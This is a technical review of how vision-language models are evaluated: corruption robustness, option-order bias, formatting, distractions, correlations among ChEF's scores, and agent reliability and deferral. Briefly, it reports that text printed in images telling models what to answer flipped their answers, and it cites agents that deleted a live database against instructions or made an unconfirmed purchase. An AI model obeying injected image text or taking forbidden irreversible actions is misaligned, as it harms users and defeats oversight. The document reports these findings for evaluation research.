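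| Model | Clean (%) | Four kinds of damage (%) | Cut from one side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1 | 84.0 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |

InternVL2.5-8B lost only one point of accuracy to ordinary image damage but half its accuracy when parts of the picture were missing. The larger drop may overstate the model's weakness, because cutting away a large part of a diagram often removes the answer. The researchers attribute 3,400 failures to missing or partly hidden option labels. When the options aren't visible, the model has no way to choose the right one. The best reply would be to say so, but a multiple-choice test doesn't reward that.

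On one chemistry set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher with part of each picture missing than with the whole picture. On the other, from an Indian entrance examination, it scored 0% on the intact pictures and 13.6% on the cut ones. Rehman and Shafique reject an error in their set-up as the explanation because they got 0% again when they repeated the test. But they used the same prompt and the same rules for reading the answers, so a fault in either would have recurred. Since the model got some questions right only when part of the picture was removed, it more likely failed to give its answers in the expected form than failed to understand the chemistry.

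The examination set is a poor basis for measuring robustness. No model scored above 21.7% on the clean images, and five of the seven did better on the damaged ones, two by more than three percentage points. All the clean scores are multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the set may contain only 46 questions, in which case GPT-4.1, tied for the best score, would have answered ten correctly.

Rehman and Shafique combine four signals into a Robustness Corruption Index, in which lower values are better:

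$$\text{RCI} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(D_{\text{acc}} + D_{\text{cal}} + D_{\text{ent}} + D_{\text{fail}}\right), \qquad D_{\text{acc}} = 1 - \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The other three terms are the change in expected calibration error, the loss of variety in the model's answers, and a weighted rate of right answers that become wrong. If a model gives no confidence, the index omits the calibration term and averages the remaining three. The accuracy term does not correct for chance, so it understates the loss for weak models. It is also undefined when accuracy on clean images is zero, as it was for Claude.

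A single index also doesn't show what went wrong. On the ScienceQA questions, LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy was identical with and without damage, yet its index was 0.182. InternVL2.5-8B lost a point of accuracy but had a much better index, 0.065. LLaVA-NeXT's stable accuracy may not be a sign of robustness, since a model that hardly uses the picture would be just as stable. Its accuracy without any images would show whether that is the explanation, but the index doesn't include it.

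### Simulated and real damage

All of these results come from good pictures damaged by software, so the tester has a clean version of every picture for comparison and knows the cause of every change. Real damage is usually a mixture. A photograph taken in a dim room may have noise, motion blur and poor focus together, and a messaging app may then shrink and compress the file. Sui and colleagues list such mixtures, along with camera faults and repeated compression, among the things BENCH-C leaves out.

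Adding up the accuracy lost to each kind of damage won't necessarily predict the loss from a mixture. Darkness alone did little harm to Saxena and colleagues' models, but darkness with noise ruined the accuracy of Ferdous's. ChEF combines several kinds of damage at random, so an image can have snow, glass blur and heavy compression together, which no camera would produce. R-Bench, a 2025 test that Sui and colleagues cite, targets real-world corruptions.

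Real photographs of poor quality often show different things from good ones, because people take them in different places and for different reasons. If a model does worse on blurred photographs, the reason may be that the questions about them are harder. A fair comparison needs a good and a bad photograph of the same scene, the same question about each, and a person to confirm that the question can still be answered from the bad one. For a user with one camera and one task, such as reading meters in a cellar, a few hundred such pairs would be better evidence than an average over 133 simulated settings.

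## Robustness to rewording, distraction and deliberate manipulation

A vision-language model can also fail on a clear image when a tester rewords the question, reorders the answer options or adds irrelevant content to the image. None of these changes affects the right answer, so a robust model should keep giving it.

### Changing the words

ChEF makes five kinds of change to the text of each question. It first puts the question in lower case and expands or contracts words such as "what's". It then rewrites the whole sentence, for example by making it more formal or translating it into another language and back. Next, it alters single words, for example by swapping in a synonym, and adds errors like those from hurried typing or a poor scan. Finally, it rotates or reverses the list of answer options.

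Shi and colleagues found that these text changes hurt the models more than image damage did. They suggest that the visual encoders were already robust, while the models became more sensitive to changes in text once visual tokens were involved. But every altered question also had its options reordered, and several of the models depended heavily on that order, so the experiment can't show how much harm the rewording and typing errors did by themselves.

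Newer evidence doesn't support a general rule that models are less robust to changes in text than to changes in images. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used a language model to reword questions and made 27 small changes to each picture, such as shifting it by a few pixels or tilting it by 30 degrees. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but "no" after the picture moved two pixels to the left. It also switched to "no" when the question became "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

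On NaturalBench, a set of questions about photographs, more than 60% of this model's answers survived every change to the picture, and a similar share survived every rewording. About half survived both. Only about 40% would have if the two weaknesses were unrelated, so questions vulnerable to one kind of change tend to be vulnerable to the other. Stronger changes to the image can do far more harm, as the losses of 23 to 29 points from warped pictures showed. The 2023 finding probably reflects the particular changes and models ChEF used.

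### Right in every order

MMBench's stricter setting, called circular evaluation, tests for the effect of option order by requiring a right answer under every rotation of the options. If $c_{ir}$ is 1 when the model answers question $i$ correctly under rotation $r$, and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{circular accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{r=1}^{m_i} c_{ir}$$

A pure guesser passes a question with $m$ options with probability $(1/m)^m$, which is 0.4% for four options, 3.7% for three and 25% for two. A model that always answers "A" passes none, because the right option comes first only once. *DatBench* (2026) applies the method to questions that need a list of options, because it nearly eliminates lucky guesses, and *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) uses it for multiple-choice questions in Polish.

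Scores fall under circular evaluation even if a model pays no attention to order, because it loses its lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with chance level $g$. Its ordinary accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)g$, so

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

Its circular accuracy should be only slightly above $k$. The last column of the table gives this prediction. The GPT-5 results come from *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), and the GPT-5.6 result comes from *Frame Evidence* (2026). Both papers use questions about spatial relations, and the predictions for them assume four options per question.

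| Model and test | Ordinary (%) | Circular (%) | Circular if the model knows or guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 43.1 | 10.2 | 22 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2, MMBench | 57.1 | 24.0 | 41 |
| InstructBLIP, MMBench | 65.7 | 46.8 | 53 |
| GPT-5-nano, MMSI | 31.3 | 9.8 | 9 |
| GPT-5, MMSI | 41.9 | 26.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6, Frame Evidence | 45.5 | 18.8 | 28 |

LLaVA's circular score is less than half the prediction, so much of its ordinary score depended on the position of the right option. Shi and colleagues found that LLaVA chose D more readily than C, and that Shikra chose A more readily than D. InstructBLIP's score was much closer to the prediction. The large falls for the two GPT-5 models are about what lucky guessing would produce and give no sign that order mattered. GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 83.4% on CoreCognition, an easier test where it had less need to guess.

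### Order or randomness?

GPT-5.6 did worse than predicted, but the order of the options may not be the reason. When the testers repeated the questions with the options in the same order, accuracy barely changed, at 45.1%, but 46.5% of the answers were different. GPT-5.6 was right both times on 28.5% of the questions when the order stayed the same, and on 28.1% to 31.3% when it differed. Reordering the options therefore affected the answers no more than repeating the questions did.

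Testers can't always remove this randomness. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models reject the setting that controls it. Even models that always pick the most probable token can give different results on different hardware. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), rerunning the test on another computing cluster with the options in their original order changed comparisons between two models by up to 11 points, about as much as reordering the options did.

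A fair test of the effect of order therefore needs a control that repeats the same order. Paruchuri and colleagues ran one on MedFrameQA, a set of medical questions with several images each. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers varied on 3% of the questions across six identical prompts, and on 10% across six orders of the images. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 10% and 14%. On MathVision, answers varied across six orders of the options on 29% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, though some of those answers would presumably have varied even if the order had stayed the same.

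The clearest evidence that option order matters comes from likelihood scoring, which involves no random choice of tokens. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, Zhang (2026) reversed the list of options for four Qwen models, which changed 30–45% of their answers on MMMU and 3.5–36% on the other tests.

Averaging over the rotations can reduce the problem. Suppose the model's score for option $i$ in position $j$ is $c_i + b_j$, where $c_i$ depends on the option and $b_j$ is a bonus for the position. Over $K$ rotations every option visits every position once, so its average score is

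$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(c_i + b_j) = c_i + \bar{b}$$

Every option gets the same average bonus $\bar{b}$, so the bonus no longer affects the choice. In practice the bonus also depends on things like the neighbouring options, so the correction is incomplete. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the correction cut the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed from 13% to 2% on CV-Bench, a test of visual perception, but only from 36% to 29% on a set of satellite photographs. It also requires running the model once for each option.

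### Letters, brackets and commas

Circular evaluation doesn't protect against changes in how the options are formatted. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) combined four kinds of label, such as "A" and "1", with four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options, making 48 formats. They tested seven models on every format, using circular evaluation throughout.

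The rankings still changed between formats. On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about pictures, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-last to first between two formats picked to show the worst case, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points. Larger models varied less. On V\*Bench, which asks about small details in pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7%, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored between 78.9% and 81.5%. The smaller model scored higher than the larger one in 7 of the 48 formats. GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%.

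Some of this variation comes from how the software splits text into tokens. It may merge "(A" into a single token, so that the prompt never contains the separate token "A" that the model has to write. Gemma 3, whose software kept the labels separate in every format, varied least.

### True but irrelevant details

Distract-Bench adds information irrelevant to the question without degrading the image. To build it, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) started with 800 questions from MathVision, MathVista and MMMU, as described in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* Annotators first made 100 examples by hand. Each addition had to be meaningful, factually correct, plausible and irrelevant to the correct answer, though it could suggest a wrong answer. For example, an addition could be a correct label on a side of a triangle that the question doesn't use.

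GPT-5.5 then wrote instructions for similar edits to the other pictures, and an image generator carried them out. People checked every result and kept 506. Sun and colleagues tested ten models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and five reasoning models built from it, Qwen3-VL-8B and its reasoning version, and GPT-4o and GPT-5. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Original picture (%) | With distraction (%) | Loss (points) |
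|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| MMR1 (reasoning, from Qwen2.5-VL) | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning, from Qwen2.5-VL) | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

Scores on the altered pictures fell more for all six open reasoning models than for the models they came from. MMR1 still scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these pictures, but the other five scored lower than their original models.

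When Sun and colleagues applied noise, blur and similar damage to the same 506 pictures, the reasoning models kept on average 1.3 percentage points more of their original accuracy than the models they came from. With distractions, they kept 5.0 points less. Training a model to reason therefore seems to leave its tolerance of poor images about the same but make it easier to distract. Five of the six comparisons use the same result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the evidence is weaker than six independent comparisons would provide.

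Ordinary image damage can still lower accuracy more than the distractions do overall. Across six general tests, damage lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy from 74.9% to 63.9%, while the distractions lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.2 points. The two comparisons used different questions, though, and the damage included severe settings and removal of the whole image.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the added detail appeared in the models' answers. It appeared in 53.4% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. The researchers take this as a sign that distractions enter the reasoning and lead to errors. That probably explains some of the errors, but GPT-5 got 18.4% of the questions wrong without a distraction and 21.9% with one, so many of its wrong answers probably had another cause. Answers to questions that are already difficult for a model may also include more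 details from the input, whether or not those details cause the errors.

### Changed backgrounds

The background of an ordinary photograph can distract a model too, but it can also help. Chandhok and colleagues asked older models to name the main object in photographs from COCO. LLaVA-NEXT was right 67.5% of the time with the original background, 72.3% with a plain one and 74.2% with a blurred one. Blurring may work best because it makes the object stand out while keeping some of the scene.

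The background became useful when the researchers blacked out the object, leaving only its silhouette. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 41.7% with the original background behind the silhouette, and to 19.4% with a white one. A model that sees a dark shape on a road may guess that it is a car. Such guesses are often right, but the same reliance on context makes models report a fork that isn't there when they see a knife. These tests don't show how models perform when the background is misleading, such as a road behind a clearly visible boat.

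### Average case and worst case

Results like these depend on how the tester combines the different versions of a question. Let $T$ be the set of allowed changes, such as the 27 small changes to a picture, and let $c_i(t)$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly after change $t$, and 0 otherwise. Average-case accuracy is the share of all altered questions that the model gets right. Worst-case accuracy counts a question only if the model gets it right after every change:

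$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T} c_i(t), \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{t \in T} c_i(t)$$

Circular accuracy is a worst-case score over the rotations. On MMSI, GPT-5's average over all rotations was 41.4%, almost the same as with the original order, but its worst-case score was 26.1%.

High average accuracy doesn't guarantee high worst-case accuracy, because the average doesn't show how failures are spread across questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions and 27 allowed changes to each. A model that fails every version of four questions has an average and a worst-case accuracy of 96%. A model that fails exactly one version of every question has an average of 96.3% but a worst-case accuracy of zero. In general, if a model fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of all altered questions, the share of questions with at least one failure can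 range from $\varepsilon$ to $|T|\varepsilon$, capped at 100%, where $|T|$ is the number of allowed changes.

Real models fall between these extremes. In the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer after 7% of the image changes, but 36% of the pictures had at least one change that altered the answer. If every picture had been equally fragile and the changes had acted independently, that share would have been 86%.

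### Accidents and deliberate changes

Accidents such as a dirty lens or a typing error happen whether or not they would fool the model, so average accuracy is the right measure of robustness to them, provided that the test includes each one about as often as it happens in practice. Worst-case accuracy matters more for deliberate manipulation, because someone who wants the model to fail can search for a change that works and try another when one doesn't.

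Even a worst-case score covers only the changes the testers tried. Adding another change can lower the score but never raise it, so the score is an upper limit on how well the model would do against someone free to try others. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks are known to be vulnerable to small changes designed to fool them, which a test of random noise would be unlikely to include.

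Changes meant to influence the answer can have a much larger effect than accidental ones. On 560 pictures from NaturalBench, small shifts changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19%, while text printed in the image telling the model what to answer changed it for 92%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 17% and 41%. Zhang also describes earlier work in which deliberately reordering the options sharply reduced accuracy.

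Average-case accuracy is enough for sorting holiday photographs, but a company that uses a model to check receipts for fraud needs the worst-case figure and a list of the changes that produced it. Comparing the model's answers across several harmlessly altered versions of a picture can also help, since Rosenfeld and colleagues found that stable answers were more often right. But they tested ordinary pictures, and a picture designed to deceive the model might produce the same wrong answer in every version.

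## Whether the six scores measure six different things

Six scores are worth reporting only if they contain information that accuracy leaves out. Shi and colleagues argue that they do, because a test like MMBench measures a mixture of abilities and the six properties reveal what underlies it. They are therefore claiming both that the properties are distinct from each other and that each adds information beyond accuracy.

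### ChEF's correlations

Shi and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation for every pair among the six scores and MMBench accuracy, across their nine models. This correlation is 1 when two scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

They concluded that calibration was independent of the other measures. Instruction following correlated with language ability, robustness and accuracy, and hallucination correlated strongly with accuracy. They attributed the link between instruction following and language ability to the request to think step by step, because a model that follows it writes more reasoning for GPT-4 to score.

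Some of these results depend on a single model. The table gives correlations calculated from the published scores, with and without Kosmos-2.

| Pair of scores | All nine models | Without Kosmos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following and robustness | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Hallucination and MMBench accuracy | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Instruction following and language ability | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Instruction following and MMBench accuracy | 0.62 | −0.08 |
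| Calibration and MMBench accuracy | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Kosmos-2 came last in instruction following, language ability, robustness and accuracy, and its trouble with the option letters probably contributed to several of these results. Two of the correlations disappear when Kosmos-2 is excluded. Shi and colleagues call its robustness score meaningless because its accuracy was close to chance.

Nine models are also too few for reliable correlations. To pass the usual 5% significance test, a correlation across nine models must exceed about 0.67. The 0.62 between instruction following and accuracy falls short, although Shi and colleagues call that relationship significant. Even a correlation that passes is very imprecise. The standard method for finding its margin of error first converts the correlation $r$ to

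$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{with standard error } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.70$ and $n = 9$, $z$ is $0.87 \pm 0.80$. Converting back to $r$ gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.93, so the two scores could be almost unrelated or almost interchangeable. Seven scores make 21 pairs, so about one pair would pass the 5% test by chance even if none were related.

The same imprecision weakens the claim that calibration is independent. The interval for its correlation with accuracy runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the two could be strongly related.

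Later evidence on calibration is mixed. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, found that calibration had a relatively low correlation with general capability. But in Wang and Rambow's picture-matching tests, more accurate models almost always had lower ECE. The results may differ because confidence varied more between models in one study than in the other. ECE can add information only when models with similar accuracy differ in confidence.

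### Scores that share a test

ChEF scores calibration, in-context learning, instruction following and robustness on the same two datasets, MMBench and ScienceQA. For each, the model writes its reasoning, and the software then compares the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that does poorly under this procedure can lose points on several properties at once, which makes the scores correlate even if the properties are unrelated.

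The in-context learning and robustness scores also share a denominator, which is the model's accuracy above chance on the unaltered questions. If a model does well on those questions by luck, both scores usually fall.

The hallucination test uses different photographs from MMBench and asks yes-or-no questions, so shared questions can't explain the correlation between the two scores, but a shared bias towards certain answers might. LLaVA, LAMM, mPLUG-Owl and Kosmos-2 answered "yes" to at least 95% of the hallucination questions, so their accuracy was close to 50%. These four models also had the lowest accuracy on MMBench. Shi and colleagues noticed that some models favoured particular option letters and attributed this to hallucination. But a model can favour "yes" or "D" without hallucinating an object, so a general answer bias seems a simpler explanation for both results.

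### Six scores on one scale

ChEF converts each model's six scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and presents them as a profile. The same number means different things for different properties, although the shared scale makes the scores look comparable. The table compares Kosmos-2 and the best of the nine models with a program that guesses at random and spreads its confidence evenly over the options.

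| Score | Random guessing | Kosmos-2 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | close to 100 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Hallucination | 50 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| Instruction following | about 33 | 16.4 | 44.5 |
| Robustness | undefined | 22.7 | 72.9 |

Kosmos-2 ranked fourth of nine in calibration, but a program with no knowledge of the answers would have scored better than every model. The robustness score is undefined for a model that guesses, because it has no accuracy above chance to lose. An in-context learning score of 50 seems to mean that demonstrations did not change accuracy. In the small extra test of GPT-4V, the model scored 43.98 even though demonstrations lowered its accuracy.

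The scores also differ in spread, with calibration ranging over only 15 points and language ability over 45, so language ability would affect the ranking far more if someone averaged the six. Much of the contrast between the high calibration scores and the low instruction-following scores comes from the formulas, but it could make these models seem to have nearly mastered calibration and to be hopeless at following instructions. Subtracting the score for guessing, where one exists, and showing the range across models would make the profile easier to read.

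### One general ability or several?

Studies with many more models have largely found that benchmark scores for text-only models mostly reflect one general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *BenchScope* (2026) estimated that six benchmarks provided only about 1.7 independent signals across 4,576 models. IFEval, the test of instruction following, added the most independent information, which supports treating that property separately. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead of one, so the number of factors depends partly on which tests and models researchers include.

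*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models that process images on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic skills. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.487. A weighted combination of the 12 scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, accounted for 55.2% of it. This combination had a correlation of 0.95 with general ability, which the paper estimated from nine other benchmarks, including MMMU and a test of reading documents.

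A shared dependence on general ability can produce correlations of this size by itself. If two scores $x$ and $y$ have nothing in common except general ability $g$, then

$$r_{xy} = r_{xg} \times r_{yg}$$

Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.7 with general ability would correlate at 0.49 with each other if they had nothing else in common. When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the part of each score that general ability predicted, the average correlation between benchmarks fell to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. Two tests in which a model points to a place in a picture still correlated at 0.80, down from 0.86, so they probably measure the same specific skill.

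The study shows that accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another. But all 12 benchmarks measure only accuracy, so the study can't show whether accuracy predicts calibration or how well a model follows instructions.

The correlations between scores also depend on which models are included. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared how models ranked on each skill in MMBench. Among the 50 weakest models, most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6. Among the 50 strongest, the correlations were noticeably lower. Weak models tend to be bad at every skill and to improve at all of them together, so including them raises the correlations. Including Kosmos-2 raised two of ChEF's correlations in the same way.

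A difference in answer format can be mistaken for a difference in ability. In *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained four models on each of 23 tasks in turn and tested them on 29. After removing a dominant general factor, they found six more. Two of these mainly separated open-ended questions from multiple-choice versions of the same datasets. When they analysed the two formats separately, similar skills, such as reading text and recalling knowledge, appeared in both. ChEF uses only one format for most of its properties, so its correlations can't separate the effect of the format from that of the property.

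### A larger test of behaviour

*PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) is the closest thing to a larger version of ChEF's analysis. It tests 42 small or low-cost models on 6,238 questions from 15 existing benchmarks and measures seven things, including accuracy, instruction following and hallucination. The hallucination questions are about something that the picture contradicts or doesn't show, and a model passes if it points out the problem.

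Instruction following and hallucination correlated at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with the other scores, so they overlap with accuracy, but accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring them. A correlation of 0.5 across 42 models has a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.70, much narrower than ChEF's intervals. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because many of the models are different sizes of the same design and tend to behave alike. A score for answering several questions in one reply correlated at 0.95 with ordinary accuracy, so it adds almost nothing to a ranking.

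The most independent score measured whether a model kept a correct answer under pressure. The tester questioned the answer up to three times, and on the third suggested a plausible wrong one. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 56.2% for the smallest model to 69.9% for the largest, but the share of correct answers kept under pressure fell from 81.0% to 41.9%. One general ability can't explain both trends. A high score isn't necessarily a strength, though, since a small model may keep its answer because it takes little account of what the user says next.

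Park and Kim combine the seven scores with a harmonic mean. Gemma-3-4B kept only 1.1% of its right answers under pressure, and its combined score was 0.065, compared with 0.38 under an ordinary average. Park and Kim prefer the harmonic mean partly because it correlates less with accuracy (0.79, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary average). This is a weak reason, because mixing in random numbers would also lower the correlation.

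### Other lists of properties

Researchers with different concerns choose different lists of qualities to measure. *VHELM* tested 22 models on 21 datasets and grouped the results under visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. It has no score for in-context learning because it never puts demonstrations in the prompt. It uses POPE, ChEF's hallucination test, to measure visual perception. Because hallucination closely followed accuracy in ChEF, that label is at least as reasonable as "hallucination".

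Some of the additions seem to measure something else. The May 2024 preview of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 81.9% on VQAv2, compared with 76.7% for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. On a test of social bias, Flash scored 74.0% and Pro 91.4%. One question in that test is whether a person in a picture is a dentist or a dental hygienist, and models get credit for answering "unclear". The test may therefore partly measure how readily a model declines to answer, which also helps against hallucination.

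Languages belong on the list for a more practical reason. When *VHELM* translated questions from English into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili, the models' largest drops in performance ranged from 8.6% for one version of GPT-4o to 33.7% for PaliGemma. A Swahili speaker couldn't learn about such a drop from any of ChEF's six scores.

The boundaries between properties are partly a matter of convention. *VHELM* counts typing errors under robustness and dialect changes under fairness, but notes that dialect could go under either. One property can also affect the scores for others. Open models often wrote long sentences when the prompt asked for a single option or number, and IDEFICS, with 80 billion parameters, scored 0.1% on VQAv2. A score that low is more likely to reflect the form of its answers than its ability to interpret images.

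### What would show that a property is distinct

A low correlation is not enough, because random error also lowers correlations. A score's reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of it, for example on two halves of the questions. If two scores have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Two scores that measure exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have an observed correlation of only 0.5. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) presents a correlation of 0.02 with a text-reading benchmark as excellent evidence that its own test is distinct, but a test that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Navasardyan and Davtyan are more careful, and say that a benchmark may be hard to predict from the others because it is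 distinctive or because it is noisy.

Two measures of the same property should also agree with each other more than either agrees with accuracy. Nobody has yet shown this for POPE and CHAIR, which both measure hallucination.

Changing one property while holding another fixed gives better evidence of whether the two are distinct than any correlation between existing models. Temperature scaling can improve calibration without changing any answers, so calibration is distinct from accuracy even if the two rise together in current models. There is also good evidence that instruction following is distinct from what general tests measure, since Xiao and colleagues' training made InternVL3.5-8B much better at following instructions without raising its average on those tests.

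The same kind of experiment suggests that hallucination may need more than one score. When Ahmed and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline questions about invalid pictures, its score on HallusionBench barely changed. Noticing that a picture is missing and reading an altered picture correctly are probably different abilities, even though researchers use "hallucination" for failures of both.

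## Why agents in use need these properties

An agent carries out actions, so its mistakes can delete a file or break a plate. Shi and colleagues chose ChEF's six properties because they thought a model needs them to be a reliable agent. They took the low scores for in-context learning, instruction following and robustness as a sign that the models of 2023 might fall short in real use. But they didn't test any agents, and every ChEF recipe uses questions about still images.

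The claim that agents in use need the six properties assumes that agents meet damaged or unfamiliar inputs, that their errors have serious consequences and build up over a task, that the properties prevent those errors or give warning of them, and that tests on still images predict how a model behaves when it acts. The first two assumptions are easy to defend, but there is much less evidence for the last.

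### What agents run into

A screen agent gets a screenshot and an instruction, then clicks or types. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests such agents with everyday disruptions, including pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, an accidentally minimised window and a network error. On robots, cameras get bumped, calibration drifts and gripper pads wear down. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) simulates eleven such changes.

The request may also be wrong. *VLN-NF* (2026), a test of robot navigation, cites an experiment in which people misremembered an object's location about once in every seven attempts. People will therefore sometimes send a household robot to fetch something from the wrong place.

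These conditions are realistic, but the tests don't show how often an agent encounters each one. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) also points out that robustness studies of screen agents use artificial or temporary changes. Real users' screens differ permanently because each user has a different history and records.

### How errors build up

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. Then

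$$P(\text{success}) = p^n, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

A four-point difference in success rate per step would look small on a benchmark, but it more than doubles the number of 20-step tasks the agent completes.

Real steps are rarely independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate the problem with two steps whose outcomes depend on the same coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In general, for two steps whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$,

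$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With 20 steps at 95% each, the true success rate could be anything from 0 to 95%, depending on how the failures cluster. Lin and colleagues found that failures did cluster in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, where agents completed runs of steps without an error more often than multiplying the per-step success rates predicted. Many agents can also retry a failed step, so the 36% figure is probably too pessimistic for most real agents, although the basic point about long tasks still holds.

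Some agent errors do far more harm than others, but a success rate counts them all equally. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

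### When to ask a person

An agent that knows it may be wrong can ask someone. Suppose a wrong action costs $L$, asking costs $D$, and the person always gives the right answer. If the agent is right with probability $p$, acting costs $L(1-p)$ on average, so acting pays only when

$$L(1-p) < D, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{D}{L}$$

With $L = 10$ and $D = 1$, the agent should act only if its probability of being right is above 0.90. A model that reports 0.95 will act, with an apparent expected loss of 0.5. If it is actually right 70% of the time, the expected loss from acting is 3, three times the loss from asking.

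Calibration alone would lower the average cost to 1, because a model that always reported 0.70 would always ask. Discrimination can lower it further: a model that gave high confidence to all its right actions and low confidence to all its wrong ones would ask only 30% of the time, at an average cost of 0.3.

The rule is a version of one that the computer scientist C. K. Chow published in 1970, and Lin and colleagues explain why it can fail for agents. The person may also make mistakes. If they are wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises from 1 to 1.5, and the threshold falls to 0.85. The harm an error does also depends on whether the agent can undo it. An agent can easily close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't easily take back an email sent to the wrong person, and asking for help afterwards achieves little.

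Two agents with the same chance of failure may therefore need different treatment. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating how much an intervention $i$ would improve the expected outcome $U$, given everything that has happened so far ($h$):

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene}, h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

This is the right quantity in principle, but it is hard to estimate because the agent never sees the outcome of the choice it didn't make.

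### How sure is a click?

Most research on confidence in computer use studies a single click. Given a screenshot and an instruction, the model outputs the coordinates of a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target.

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, have the model choose a point ten times for the same screenshot and measure how far the points spread. Software groups them into regions and works out each region's share $p_i$ of the total density. The measure with the most weight in their score is

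$$U = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

It is 0 if all the points fall in one region and 0.5 if they form two equally dense regions. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of tasks in professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, the combined score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82 for six models.

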